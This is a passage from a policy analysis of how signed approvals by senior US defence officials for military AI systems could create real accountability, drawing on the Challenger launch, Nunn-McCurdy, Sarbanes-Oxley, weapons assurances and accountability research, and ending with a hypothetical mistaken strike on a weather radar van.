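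The policy update in the House text comes close to combining a range with an expiry date, and it would cover both example systems. The Department would have to set procedures for rapidly fielding systems after material changes to software, models, data or operational context, and timelines for re-reviewing approved systems. It would report to Congress twice a year through 2032 on which systems it had approved, restricted or suspended.

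The Department would still decide which changes were material and how long an approval lasted. It could therefore allow a new model into System B on day 30 and schedule the trial with staff for later. Congress could prevent this by requiring that trial before anyone uses the new model to recommend real targets.

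## What other signature requirements have achieved

Every rule described so far is based on the assumption that requiring a senior official's signature changes what people do. There is almost no evidence on this from Directive 3000.09, because at the last public count no weapons had gone through its review. But governments have long required senior people to certify other things, such as spacecraft, weapons budgets and company accounts, and some of those requirements have produced decades of results.

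### The Challenger launch

Before each space shuttle flight, contractors certified in writing that their parts were ready. NASA's project managers endorsed those certificates and passed them to the manager of the shuttle programme. An Associate Administrator from NASA headquarters then chaired a final review about two weeks before launch. Challenger's final review took place on 15 January 1986, and NASA certified every element as ready. On 28 January, Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard.

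Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. NASA had known since 1982 that a failure there could destroy the shuttle. In July 1985, after an earlier flight came back with a badly eroded seal, the agency placed a constraint on later launches. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall centre, then waived it six times in a row.

The Rogers Commission, which investigated the Space Shuttle Challenger accident, found that neither the Associate Administrator, Jesse Moore, nor the programme manager, Arnold Aldrich, knew about the constraint or the waivers. Joseph Kilminster, a vice president at the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, signed the company's certificate on 9 January. Neither the certificate nor anything else in the "several inches of paper" from that flight's reviews mentions the O-ring problem.

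On the afternoon before the launch, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature would be about 26°F (−3°C). The coldest previous launch had been at 53°F (12°C), and that evening they advised NASA not to launch below that temperature. Managers from Marshall challenged the advice. Thiokol's managers then conferred among themselves, overruled their engineers, and sent a fax, signed by Kilminster, recommending launch. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, kept arguing for a delay and said he wouldn't want to explain the launch to a board of inquiry, but was told that this was not his concern.

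The signed fax helped keep Thiokol's objections from reaching more senior officials. William Lucas, the director of Marshall, heard on the morning of the launch that some people at Thiokol had wanted to wait. When the Commission asked why he hadn't told Moore or Aldrich, he said he had seen a document signed by Kilminster indicating that the cold would not be significant. Moore, Aldrich, the launch director and the head of the Kennedy Space Center all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. The launch director said he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known.

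Mulloy disputed part of this, testifying that he had told everyone about the O-rings and that the review records would prove it. Aldrich searched those records and found that one earlier review had described the erosion in some detail, while later ones noted only that it had happened again and was not a concern. The booster project didn't class erosion as an "anomaly", so it never entered the log that would have brought it to Aldrich's office.

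The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), put less weight on concealment. She argued that NASA's staff had mostly followed their own rules, and that each flight that survived some O-ring erosion made erosion seem more normal. If she is right, better reporting lines would not have been enough, because staff no longer thought they had much to report. The loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 supports her argument, since managers had again treated a known hazard, foam breaking off the fuel tank, as routine.

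The same thing could happen to System A's file if the programme logs a near miss at an airport's radar as a "transient" instead of an error. The working group might then never see it, and three officials could sign without knowing about it. To prevent this, the programme could send officials every waiver and every formal objection, even those that someone lower down considers settled. The Commission complained that NASA had no system that forced waivers to the attention of every level of management.

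The comparison with NASA is loose in other ways. NASA certified individual flights, so its decision was closer to a commander's launch order than to the approval of a type of weapon. The shuttle also failed on live television, and a public inquiry followed, whereas the Army may never find out if System A hits the wrong radar deep in enemy territory.

### The Nunn-McCurdy Act

Since 1982 the Nunn-McCurdy Act has required the Pentagon to tell Congress when a major weapons programme runs far over budget. A "critical" breach occurs when the cost per unit rises at least 25 per cent above the current estimate or 50 per cent above the original one. Under a 2009 amendment, the Secretary of Defense must end a programme in critical breach unless he or she certifies in writing, among other things, that the programme is essential to national security, that the new cost estimate is reasonable and that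 the managers can control further growth.

This rule is stricter than anything in Directive 3000.09, because an existing programme ends if nobody signs. In practice somebody usually does. *The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (Schwartz and O'Connor, 2016), a Congressional Research Service report, lists 24 critical breaches from 2007 to 2015 and names three programmes that the Pentagon ended after a breach in that period: the Armed Reconnaissance Helicopter, the VH-71 presidential helicopter and a family of Army radios. No official count of certificates has surfaced, but at most 21 of the 24 breaches can have led to a certificate.

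Other counts differ a little. POGO's *Amend Nunn-McCurdy Act to Improve Defense Acquisition Oversight*, a fact sheet that argues for a tougher law, counts four terminations since 2007. GAO's *Trends in Nunn-McCurdy Cost Breaches for Major Defense Acquisition Programs* (2011) covers 1997 to 2009 and finds 39 critical breaches and only two programmes that the Pentagon declined to recertify. At least five more programmes, including the VH-71, ended after a breach, but GAO could not tell whether the breach was the reason. Of the 47 programmes with a breach of any size, 18 had more than one.

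In January 2024 the Air Force reported a critical cost breach in the Sentinel, a nuclear missile meant to replace the Minuteman III. Secretary Lloyd Austin delegated the decision on whether to certify the programme to William LaPlante, the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. LaPlante certified it in July at an estimated $140.9 billion, 81 per cent above the 2020 estimate, according to DoD News' *Department of Defense announces results of Sentinel Nunn-McCurdy Review*. The Pentagon published no report of the six-month review behind his decision, according to Arms Control Today's *Overbudget ICBM Program Survives Review*.

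LaPlante also withdrew the programme's approval for full development and ordered the Air Force to restructure the programme. On 5 December 2026, almost 29 months later, the Pentagon was close to restoring the approval but had not yet done so, according to *As Clock Ticks Down on 2026, Sentinel EMD Re-Certification Near, Official Says* (Wolfe, 2026). Work had continued in the meantime, and the Air Force had put an inert missile on a test pad in California.

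LaPlante certified that the managers can now control the programme, but this is still in dispute. In September 2025 GAO reported that the Air Force had no risk management plan for the most complex project it had ever undertaken, and that it might have to keep the Minuteman III until 2050, 14 years longer than planned. By February 2026 the Air Force had responded that the findings were out of date, according to Defense One (2026).

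OCX, a new ground control system for GPS satellites, is an older case that has had time to finish. The Air Force reported a critical breach in it in June 2016, and Frank Kendall, then the Under Secretary in charge of acquisition, certified the program that October. He found that no alternative would provide acceptable capability at lower cost, according to Inside GNSS's *Pentagon Tells Congress It Wants GPS OCX*. GPS World's *DoD certifies GPS OCX program to Congress* reports that officials had considered ending OCX but judged this unworkable because a replacement would take too long to design and field.

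Nine and a half years later, on 17 April 2026, the Pentagon cancelled OCX anyway. The program could not deliver what was needed soon enough and at acceptable risk, according to the U.S. Space Force's *USSF terminates program for the Global Positioning System Next Generation Operational Control* (2026). The Space Force puts the cost at about $6.27 billion, and GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) puts it at more than $7 billion. The Space Force now plans to improve the old ground system.

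The OCX case shows how hard it is to refuse approval once most of the money has been spent. An official who first sees System A after the Army has bought several hundred munitions will be in much the same position, which is a good argument for the directive's earlier approval, before formal development. The case doesn't prove that Kendall was wrong in 2016, when improving the old system may have looked worse than it does now. He also kept up quarterly reviews and made OCX's future depend on the contractor's performance.

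The law has changed behaviour in ways Congress did not want. According to a press report that Schwartz and O'Connor cite, the Marine Corps cut a planned purchase of new attack helicopters from 105 to 58, and the programme's manager said the aim was to avoid a critical breach. Until 2006, programmes could also avoid a breach by adopting a higher cost estimate as their new starting point. Congress then required growth to be measured from the original estimate as well, which put 11 more programmes in significant breach.

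Nunn-McCurdy breaches of all sizes fell from an average of about 5.7 a year from 1997 to 2009 to 2.4 a year in the decade from 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025). Schwartz and O'Connor write that few analysts credit the Act for the improvement. Tighter budgets, fewer new programmes and better estimates could all explain it.

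A fixed limit that ends an approval automatically is still worth copying, but it needs to be based on something measurable. The Pentagon knows what a missile costs, but it would not know within a month that System A's error rate had risen by a quarter, from 0.5 to 0.625 per cent, because the expected number of errors in 80 attacks would rise only from 0.4 to 0.5. System B suits such a limit better, because planted errors can produce a usable count every week.

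Even a measurable limit can give false alarms. The Air Force once halved its order for a small bomb because it needed fewer. The price of each bomb fell slightly, but the development costs were spread over fewer bombs, so the cost per unit rose 17 per cent and crossed the lower of the Act's two thresholds. Congress later relaxed the rules for critical breaches caused mainly by a change in quantity.

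### Chief executives and company accounts

After accounting frauds brought down Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It requires the chief executive and the finance chief of every listed company to sign each quarterly and annual report. They certify that they have read the report, that to their knowledge it contains no important falsehood, and that they have evaluated the company's internal controls. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report faces up to 10 years in prison, or up to 20 if they did so wilfully.

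In the summer of 2002, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, ordered the heads of 947 large companies to swear to their recent accounts. Two studies used share prices to test whether investors valued these signatures. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) found that prices hardly reacted, whether or not a company's executives certified on time. *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (Chang, Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2006) found that the shares of certifying companies rose. Because two careful studies disagree, any effect was probably small.

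There is better evidence that managers changed how they reported profits. *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2008) found that, until 2002, companies increasingly used accounting judgements to make their results look better, and that they did so much less afterwards. But they made more use of business decisions for the same purpose, such as cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward, and an executive who does this can still sign an honest report.

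That study can't separate the effect of the signature from everything else that happened in 2002. The same law created a regulator for auditors and required companies to test their financial controls, and the scandals alone would have made managers more careful. *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev, 2010) comes closer. Companies with less than $75 million of shares in public hands did not at first have to do the tests. Iliev compared companies near that line and found that those doing the tests reported their earnings more cautiously. Executives on both sides of the line had to sign, so the difference must come from the testing. The testing was expensive, and on balance it lowered the market value of small companies.

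Prosecutors have rarely used the criminal penalty for false certification. The first chief executive to stand trial under it was Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a hospital company that had overstated its earnings by billions of dollars. All five of the company's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud, and one, Weston Smith, also admitted to a false certification. Scrushy said his subordinates had deceived him, and in 2005 a jury acquitted him on every count. To convict, prosecutors must prove that the executive knew the report was false. If they can, they can usually charge ordinary fraud too, so the certificate adds little to their case.

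A civil rule in the same law is easier to apply. If a company has to correct its accounts because of misconduct, the SEC can make the chief executive and chief financial officer repay a year's bonuses and profits from share sales, even if they didn't know about the misconduct. In 2011 Maynard Jenkins, the former head of the car-parts retailer CSK Auto, agreed to return $2.8 million, although the SEC had not accused him of taking part in the company's fraud.

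System B's approving official would face less outside scrutiny than a chief executive. Executives sign four times a year, outside auditors examine the annual accounts, and shareholders who lose money can sue. Under S. 4656, an Under Secretary might sign only once, based on a classified file that few outsiders will read. If Congress only added a penalty for knowingly signing a false determination, the officials who had read the least would be the hardest to punish. It would be better to make officials certify what they examined and which testers they questioned, because they can't plead ignorance of their own actions.

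### Written assurances about American weapons

In February 2024 President Biden issued National Security Memorandum 20, which required written assurances from foreign governments that received American weapons. A senior official had to promise that the country would use the weapons in line with the law of war and would not arbitrarily block US-supported humanitarian aid. The State and Defense Departments had to judge whether the promises were credible and reliable, and report to Congress.

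The Departments' first report, on 10 May 2024, covered seven countries then in armed conflict: Colombia, Iraq, Israel, Kenya, Nigeria, Somalia and Ukraine. They accepted the assurances of all seven. They wrote that it was "reasonable to assess" that Israeli forces had used American weapons in ways inconsistent with the law of war or with best practice for protecting civilians, but that they lacked the complete information needed to reach findings on particular strikes. Deliveries under the memorandum could continue.

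It is hard to see what evidence would have led to a refusal. The Departments needed to know what a given bomb had hit and what the crew had known beforehand, but the government that had signed the assurances held most of the records that would show this, and the memorandum didn't require it to share them. Biden held back a shipment of heavy bombs that month because of Israel's planned assault on the city of Rafah, not because he had rejected the assurances.

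The reporting duty achieved more than the promises did, because it made the administration publicly state a conclusion about Israel that it would probably have preferred to leave unsaid. The Trump administration withdrew the memorandum in February 2025. It could do so without asking Congress, and the Pentagon could withdraw Directive 3000.09 in the same way.

This regime is the closest of these to military AI in subject, because it concerned lawful conduct in war. The signatures were different in kind, because a foreign minister was promising future behaviour, whereas an Under Secretary vouches for tests that have already happened. But AI approvals also contain promises, such as "Operators will exercise appropriate judgment". Nobody can check that promise unless System B logs how long staff spent on each recommendation and someone outside the headquarters can read the log.

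### Experiments on accountability and signing

Psychologists have studied how accountability affects individual judgement more closely than these signature regimes allow. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed experiments in which people expected to have to justify a judgement to someone else. This made them think more carefully and self-critically only under fairly narrow conditions. They had to know they would have to justify their judgement before they formed an opinion, and they had to be unaware of the audience's own view. The audience also had to be well informed, care about accuracy, want to hear how they had decided, and have a legitimate reason to ask.

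Without those conditions, the effect can disappear or reverse. People who know what their audience wants tend to move towards it, and people who have already committed themselves focus on defending what they did. In one of Tetlock's experiments, published in 1983, participants read evidence from a criminal case. Those who knew from the start that they would have to explain their verdict weighed early and late evidence about equally. Those who learned this only after reading were swayed by the early evidence as much as participants who never had to explain their verdict.

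An Under Secretary's position is poor by this standard. The official usually knows that the Secretary wants System A, and will be questioned, if at all, after an accident and about the accident. Congress could improve this by having an experienced tester on a committee's staff interview the official, after both approvals and refusals, about how he or she weighed the evidence. The official would need to know about the interview before reviewing the evidence.

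Accountability can also make people worse at ignoring useless information, because they try to take account of everything. This is another reason to keep approval files short. Much of this research used students making low-stakes judgements alone, whereas an Under Secretary has a staff, a career at stake and long practice in justifying decisions. The findings on when accountability helps or harms judgement probably apply to senior officials better than the findings on how much.

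For several years, moving the signature to the top of a form seemed to be a much easier way to make signatures work. Shu, Mazar, Gino and colleagues (2012) reported that people filled in forms more honestly if they signed before giving the information than if they signed at the bottom. In their largest study, of about 13,500 car insurance policies, customers who signed first reported driving about 10 per cent more miles, which would tend to raise their premiums.

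In 2020 all five original researchers and two others published six experiments that failed to reproduce the finding. Signing first made no difference, even in a close repeat, with 1,235 people, of one of the original tests. The following year the research blog Data Colada published strong evidence that somebody had fabricated the insurance data, and the journal retracted the 2012 paper. So there is no good reason to think that moving the signature line on a determination would make officials more candid. But these experiments mainly compared signature positions, so they don't show whether requiring a signature helps at all.

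### What the effective rules had in common

| Regime | Who could check what the signer certified | What followed a bad result | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle flight readiness | Other NASA managers, mostly from the same reports | A public inquiry, after the deaths | Complete paperwork that left out the main danger |
| Nunn-McCurdy Act | The Pentagon's cost office and Congress | Loss of development approval, and a forced restructuring | Few programmes ended, and some managers avoided the limit |
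| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Auditors, a regulator and investors | Repayment of bonuses, and occasionally prison | Less manipulation of accounts, more of business decisions |
| 2024 assurances | US officials without full access to the facts | Possible suspension of weapons | All seven sets accepted |

Outside checking seems to matter most. Company reporting improved where people who didn't work for the signer examined the same facts, and Iliev's comparison suggests that the examination had its own effect. Moore and Aldrich, by contrast, had only the information their subordinates chose to send them. The officials who judged the 2024 assurances relied heavily on information from governments that wanted the weapons.

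The next factor is whether consequences are automatic. When LaPlante certified the Sentinel, the law still required him to withdraw its development approval, and the Air Force has spent more than two years trying to regain it. The memorandum on assurances let officials decide whether a broken promise should have consequences, and they had strong diplomatic reasons to decide that it should not.

Harsh penalties look less important than they sound. Chief executives have rarely faced a realistic threat of twenty years in prison, while losing a year's bonus is a smaller penalty but much easier to impose. Four regimes are too few to settle this, especially since they differ in many other ways. Cost overruns and false profits can also be measured in money, which makes them easier to track than attacks on the wrong target.

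By these standards, Directive 3000.09 and S. 4656 both need strengthening. The bill requires the official to sign and the Department to keep logs, but it doesn't require anyone outside the Department to compare the determination with the logs, and it specifies no result that would end the approval. The directive provides for independent testing of some weapons, but it doesn't guarantee that the testers' report reaches the three officials unedited. Congress could fix that with a simple requirement that the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation send results directly to whoever signs, with a copy to the Armed Services Committees. An Under Secretary who then approved System A against the testers' advice could not say afterwards, as Moore and Aldrich did, that nobody had told him.

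## Whether a signature makes anyone answerable

Taking away an official's excuses helps only if somebody has the power to demand an explanation and act on it. Neither Senator Gillibrand's bill, S. 4656, nor Directive 3000.09 clearly makes the people who approve a system answer to anyone outside the Pentagon.

### What accountability requires

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, defines accountability more strictly than people do in everyday usage. He describes a relationship in which a person must explain and justify their conduct to a body he calls a forum, such as a legislature, a court, an auditor or a superior. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the person may face consequences.

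The consequences can be informal, such as public disgrace. Somebody other than the forum may impose them, as usually happens when an auditor exposes waste. Bovens requires only that consequences be possible, because otherwise the person is just supplying information. Publishing a document does not meet this definition, since nobody has to defend it. Giving orders does not either, because a Secretary can direct an Under Secretary for years without asking for reasons.

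People also call officials "accountable" as praise for being open and fair, which Bovens treats as a separate idea in *Two Concepts of Accountability*. A conscientious Under Secretary may be accountable in that sense under any rule, but a law is needed for those who are less conscientious.

The U.S. Senate text of S. 4656 requires the approving official to sign, but the Secretary must explain, through notices to Congress and a yearly briefing on how the Department is carrying out the approval rules. The bill never calls the approving official "accountable".

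Other proposals focus on the people who use the weapon. Senator Schiff's bill would require a designated commander to be accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). Section 1653 of the Senate committee's defence bill would require regulations to keep the use of force under a clear, accountable chain of command, which does not include an Under Secretary who approves System A for service.

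### The argument in five steps

The case for a written determination as a source of accountability depends on five claims:

1. The signature identifies a person who made the decision.
2. That person knew enough to be fairly held responsible.
3. That person could have refused.
4. Some body with the power to question that person will see the document.
5. That body can impose a cost, or get somebody else to impose one.

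All five have to be true in the same case. If they were independent and each 80 per cent likely, all five would hold about 33 per cent of the time (0.8 to the power of 5). The 80 per cent is invented, but it illustrates how a rule can fail more often than it works even when each step is likely to hold.

### Identifying who decided

A signature shows who approved System A, but not who caused a mistaken attack. An engineer may have left a type of radar out of the munition's library, a tester may have chosen unsuitable trial sites, and an analyst may have cut the warning from the summary. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, calls this the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to a decision, each is less likely to feel responsible, and outsiders find it harder to identify who is responsible.

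Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, judges each official's responsibility by what they caused and whether they acted willingly. He rejects two common approaches, blaming whoever is at the top and blaming the whole organisation, as distortions. By Thompson's test, an Under Secretary's signature is good evidence about the decision to approve but weak evidence about everything that went into the file.

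Thompson responds to the problem by asking narrower questions. Even if nobody can fairly be blamed for all the harm a weapon does in a war, somebody decided not to test it against civilian weather radars. He criticises the 9/11 Commission for deliberately avoiding such questions. Its report used phrases such as "information was not shared" without naming who had failed to share it, so reformers couldn't tell which jobs needed to change. A determination that reads "System A was assessed as acceptable" has the same defect.

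Thompson would also appoint someone in advance to watch the process. For military AI, this could be an official outside the weapons programmes who compares determinations with incident records every year and reports to Congress. If nobody was testing munitions against civilian radars, that official would have to explain why the gap went unnoticed. This would add another person to a crowded process, but that person would have a single duty and no interest in getting the weapon into service.

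### Whether the official knew enough

An approving official can't foresee every mistake a weapon will make. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues in *Killer Robots* (2007) that nobody could fairly be blamed when a very advanced weapon makes one. He imagines an aircraft that decides, for reasons of its own, to bomb soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its programmers could not predict the choice, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. The officer who sent the aircraft did not control the choice. Punishing the machine makes no sense, because it can't suffer. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be wrong, because an army owes even its enemies someone who can answer for their deaths.

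System A is much simpler than that aircraft. Sparrow grants that existing autonomous weapons are more like long-range artillery, where an officer who fires accepts that a shell may land in the wrong place. He also argues that manufacturers who disclose a limitation are no longer responsible for it, because whoever sends the weapon into battle anyway takes on the risk. A list of known failures in System A's file therefore both warns the officials who approve the weapon and moves responsibility for those failures from the programme to them, which gives them a good reason to read it.

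Governments agree that a person must answer for a weapon, but they disagree about who. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites a statement by the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons that accountability cannot pass to machines. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high enough standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever a robot does. A senior official's signature comes close to this. The arrangement answers Sparrow's worry about fairness because the official volunteers, but it creates accountability only if an institution can later hold the official to that promise.

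Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, disagree with Sparrow and argue that the crucial moral issue is whether the weapon distributes risk fairly, not who is responsible. According to *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022), they expect liability to vary by case, falling sometimes on the operator and sometimes on a contractor.

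People living near an airport care more about System A's error rate than about who gets punished. But somebody has to check that the error rate is low, and officials who expect to be questioned have more reason to check. In *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News*, Müller claims that autonomous weapons make it easier to hold people accountable for war crimes. That is plausible for a system that records everything it does, but less so for a munition that destroys its own log on impact.

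The more common excuse is "I didn't know". *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) points out that the time between authorising an attack and carrying it out lets a commander disclaim knowledge of what the system did. An approving official, who may have signed years earlier, can use the same excuse more easily. Thompson answers that officials can be answerable for a mistake they did not specifically foresee, because some faults are so common that any competent official should expect them and take precautions. Test programmes always leave out some civilian equipment, so an official who never asked what System A's trials had left out could not fairly plead ignorance.

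### Whether the official could have refused

The President can dismiss Under Secretaries at any time, and one who blocks a weapon the President wants may lose the job. That would be a real loss, but people at this level can usually find other work, and fear of dismissal is a poor excuse for approving a weapon they believe is unsafe.

Senior officials do sometimes refuse. In October 1973, President Nixon ordered Attorney General Elliot Richardson to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson resigned instead, and the order passed to his deputy, William Ruckelshaus, who also refused. The Solicitor General, Robert Bork, then carried it out. The refusals didn't prevent the dismissal, but they made it politically damaging for Nixon, mainly because the public learned of them within hours. A refusal to approve System A might remain classified for decades.

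The Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs must obey lawful orders, but an order to knowingly sign a false statement would not be lawful. A superior could put much more pressure on an official who only doubts the statement, by insisting that the tests were good enough. An official who has already put the doubt in writing can better resist that pressure.

### Who sees the document

The committees can ask for a determination, although nobody has to send it to them, and they have members and staff who are allowed to read classified papers. But they need a reason to ask, usually an accident they have heard about.

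Outsiders may not hear about it when military AI contributes to civilian harm. The Department has greatly reduced the staff and money for assessing such harm, according to Just Security, and the Senate bills on military AI do not require reviews after a strike in which AI contributed to it. In July 2026, the Pentagon had still not publicly completed its investigation of the February strike on the Iranian girls' school, although journalists had already reported that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence. The Department has not publicly attributed that strike to an AI error, but the delay shows how long outsiders may wait for an official account, even in a well-known case.

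Secrecy can also let an official answer to somebody without answering to the public. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) separates cases in which people can't explain a decision to others from cases in which public institutions give citizens no explanation. A classified determination might help with the first problem but not the second. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* similarly notes that a government can assemble all the evidence international law would require to attribute an autonomous system's attack to a state, and still show none of it to its own public.

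An unclassified page could list the officials, the date, the type of mission and any formal objection without revealing which radars System A recognises.

### What each body could do

| Body | What it can demand | What it can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed Services Committees | Documents and testimony, by subpoena if necessary | Criticise officials in public, propose funding limits, obstruct a nomination | The majority may support the President |
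| Defense Department inspector general | Documents and interviews | Publish findings, recommend discipline, refer crimes to prosecutors | Cannot punish anyone |
| Federal courts | Evidence in a case before them | Imprison or fine the guilty, occasionally award damages | Somebody must first bring a case they can hear |
| Military justice | Evidence and testimony | Reprimand, demote or imprison service members | Does not normally reach civilian officials |
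| President | Anything in the Department | Dismiss officials | May have wanted the weapon, and can pardon federal crimes |

The committees are the most natural forum because they already oversee the Department. A hearing on System A could embarrass an official on television, and the Senate could later refuse to confirm that person for another post. But if an official defies a subpoena, Congress generally relies on the Justice Department to prosecute, and that department works for the same President. Bovens also describes a problem of many eyes, in which different forums expect different things. For example, one committee member may ask why an official approved System A, while another asks why the approval took so long.

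The inspector general can investigate more patiently and can compel former officials to testify. But the Secretary can stop an inquiry that needs access to sensitive operational plans or intelligence, and Congress must be told within 30 days. The President can also remove the inspector general. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed Robert Storch, who then held the post, without giving Congress the advance notice the law requires. A judge later found the dismissal unlawful but did not reinstate him.

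The officials who approve System A are not equally subject to military justice. A court-martial could try the Vice Chairman for neglect of duty, but not an Under Secretary who signed the same page. In practice, those disciplined after a mistaken strike tend to be people close to it. The US military charged nobody with a crime after either of two strikes in Afghanistan that did not involve AI. It disciplined 16 of its members, including a general, after a US aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz in 2015 and killed 42 people. It punished no one after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in 2021.

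Victims have little chance in US courts. The government has given up its immunity for many accidents, but not for the combat activities of its forces in wartime or for harm suffered abroad. After the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner, families of those killed sued the government and companies that had helped build the ship's combat system. A federal appeals court rejected both claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992) because the crew had been engaged in combat. The owners of a Sudanese factory that US missiles destroyed in 1998 also lost, because judges held that the decision to attack was a political question. Even where a suit could proceed, the government could try to withhold the evidence as a state secret.

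Under international law, the United States is responsible for what its armed forces do, whether a person or a machine carried out the attack. That responsibility might lead to a payment to the victims' families, as it eventually did for the Vincennes, but it would not require the official who approved the weapon to explain anything.

The officials who sign may also leave office. If each of the three approving officials independently had an even chance of still being in office two years later, the chance that all three remained would be one in eight. A new administration could replace both Under Secretaries at once. Committees can still question former officials, but nobody can dismiss them. The House impeached William Belknap, a former Secretary of War, in 1876, hours after he resigned over corruption. The Senate acquitted him, largely because many senators believed they couldn't convict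 someone who had left office.

### A knowingly false determination

Roberto González, the anthropologist who criticised the 2026 bills in Responsible Statecraft, asked what penalties would apply to military personnel who broke them. He saw little point in the bills if the only penalty was a reprimand. S. 4656 contains no penalty for a false or careless determination, gives the inspector general no role, and creates no right to sue.

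A deliberate lie would be a crime under existing law. Section 1001 of the federal criminal code punishes anyone who knowingly and wilfully makes an important false statement in a matter before the federal government, with up to five years in prison. It applies to an internal determination and to documents the Department must by law send to Congress. Military law similarly punishes service members who sign a false official document with intent to deceive.

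Prosecutors would struggle to use either law against an official who signs a bare determination. "I determine that System B satisfies the requirements" is mostly an opinion, and the official can nearly always claim to have believed it. A reasoned determination also includes factual claims, such as "Staff accepted one of 29 wrong recommendations." If the official knew the number was nine, that statement would be knowingly false. A reasoned determination therefore exposes the signer to more legal risk, which may be why some officials would prefer not to write one.

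The executive branch would decide whether to prosecute, and it has seldom been eager to charge its own leaders. In March 2013 James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, told a Senate committee that the National Security Agency did not knowingly collect data on millions of Americans. Three months later, leaked documents showed that it did. Clapper said he had made a mistake, and nobody charged him.

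Prosecutors also generally have only five years from a false statement to bring charges. An official who lied in an approval dated 1 March 2027 could therefore generally not be charged after March 2032, even if troops kept using the weapon for 20 years. If approvals expired every 12 months, officials would have to make a fresh statement each year, and each false one would start a new five-year period.

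None of this covers an Under Secretary who signed in good faith without reading the file. The realistic penalties for such carelessness are dismissal, a critical report from the inspector general and an unpleasant hearing.

### The operator and the people who prepared the file

When an automated system fails, the person nearest to it often gets the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares that person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Blaming the operator protects the reputation of the technology and its designers.

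At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor. The control room had no direct display of the water level they needed to know, but early news reports blamed human error. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had failed to recognise her correctly, and the car's built-in automatic braking was switched off while Uber's software was driving. Prosecutors decided Uber was not criminally liable, but the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation.

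Certification can make this worse. As Elish explains, an aircraft's autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, only the pilot can have malfunctioned under the terms of the certificate. Similarly, if a determination for System B states that trained staff will check every recommendation, every wrong strike could look like a failure by staff.

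To prevent this, the official should record the assumptions about those staff on which the approval depends. Suppose the official assumes they will have four minutes for each recommendation, but a wartime headquarters gives them 30 seconds. The written assumption would lead an investigator to ask who set the pace, when they would otherwise probably ask why a tired sergeant clicked "accept".

Elish also describes a case where operators were not blamed. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation machine gave several patients massive overdoses because of a software fault. The technicians could not see the error, and investigators had months to find the cause before the story became widely known. System A's operator is in a similar position, because nobody can watch or correct the munition once it is out of radio range. Staff using System B are more exposed to blame, since a person approves every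 target.

A senior official's signature can also protect people lower down who were at fault. Thompson warns that when a leader publicly "takes responsibility", the leader usually suffers little and the search for anyone else responsible often stops. An Under Secretary could take responsibility for an accident with System A in this way, and nobody would learn that the programme manager had left five failed trials out of the file. The remedy is for the people who prepared the file to sign for their own work as well. The lawyer would sign the legal opinion, and the programme manager would sign a statement that the file included every failed trial.

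### A weather van on the coast

Suppose three officials approve System A under the directive on 1 March 2027. The munition has made no errors in 299 trials over a desert, where the objects it had to avoid included airport radars. In November, the enemy moves its air defences to the coast, and a brigade launches System A there at night. One munition destroys a van carrying a weather service's mobile radar and kills its crew of three. None of the trials took place on a coast or included a mobile weather radar.

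In one version of events, the officials wrote only: "We have verified that System A meets the requirements. We approve it for fielding." An investigator could then ask:

- **The programme manager**, whether the officials knew what the trials had left out. The manager could point to page 612 of the file.
- **The tester**, why there was no weather radar. The tester could reply that the approved test plan didn't call for one.
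- **The lawyer**, whether the legal review covered coasts. The lawyer could say that it covered the intended use described in the file, which nobody had limited to deserts.
- **The approving officials**, what they thought they were approving. They could say that the weapon met the requirements and that choosing where to launch it was the commander's job.
- **The commander**, why the brigade used System A on the coast. The commander could say that the approval set no limit on place.
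- **The operator**, who entered the search area, whether it was the one ordered.

Everyone has a plausible answer, and in most cases it is that somebody else was responsible. The commander is in the weakest position, because the directive requires commanders to use a weapon consistently with its testing, yet the commander may never have seen the test report. The operator has the least to explain if the search area was correct, but will probably take most of the blame if one digit was wrong, even though the munition should not have attacked a weather van anywhere.

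In the other version, the officials wrote: "We approve version 3 for the desert area on the attached map. Coastal trials are not complete, and we do not approve its use there. No trial included a mobile weather radar. We accept that risk because no civilian agency is known to use one in the approved area."

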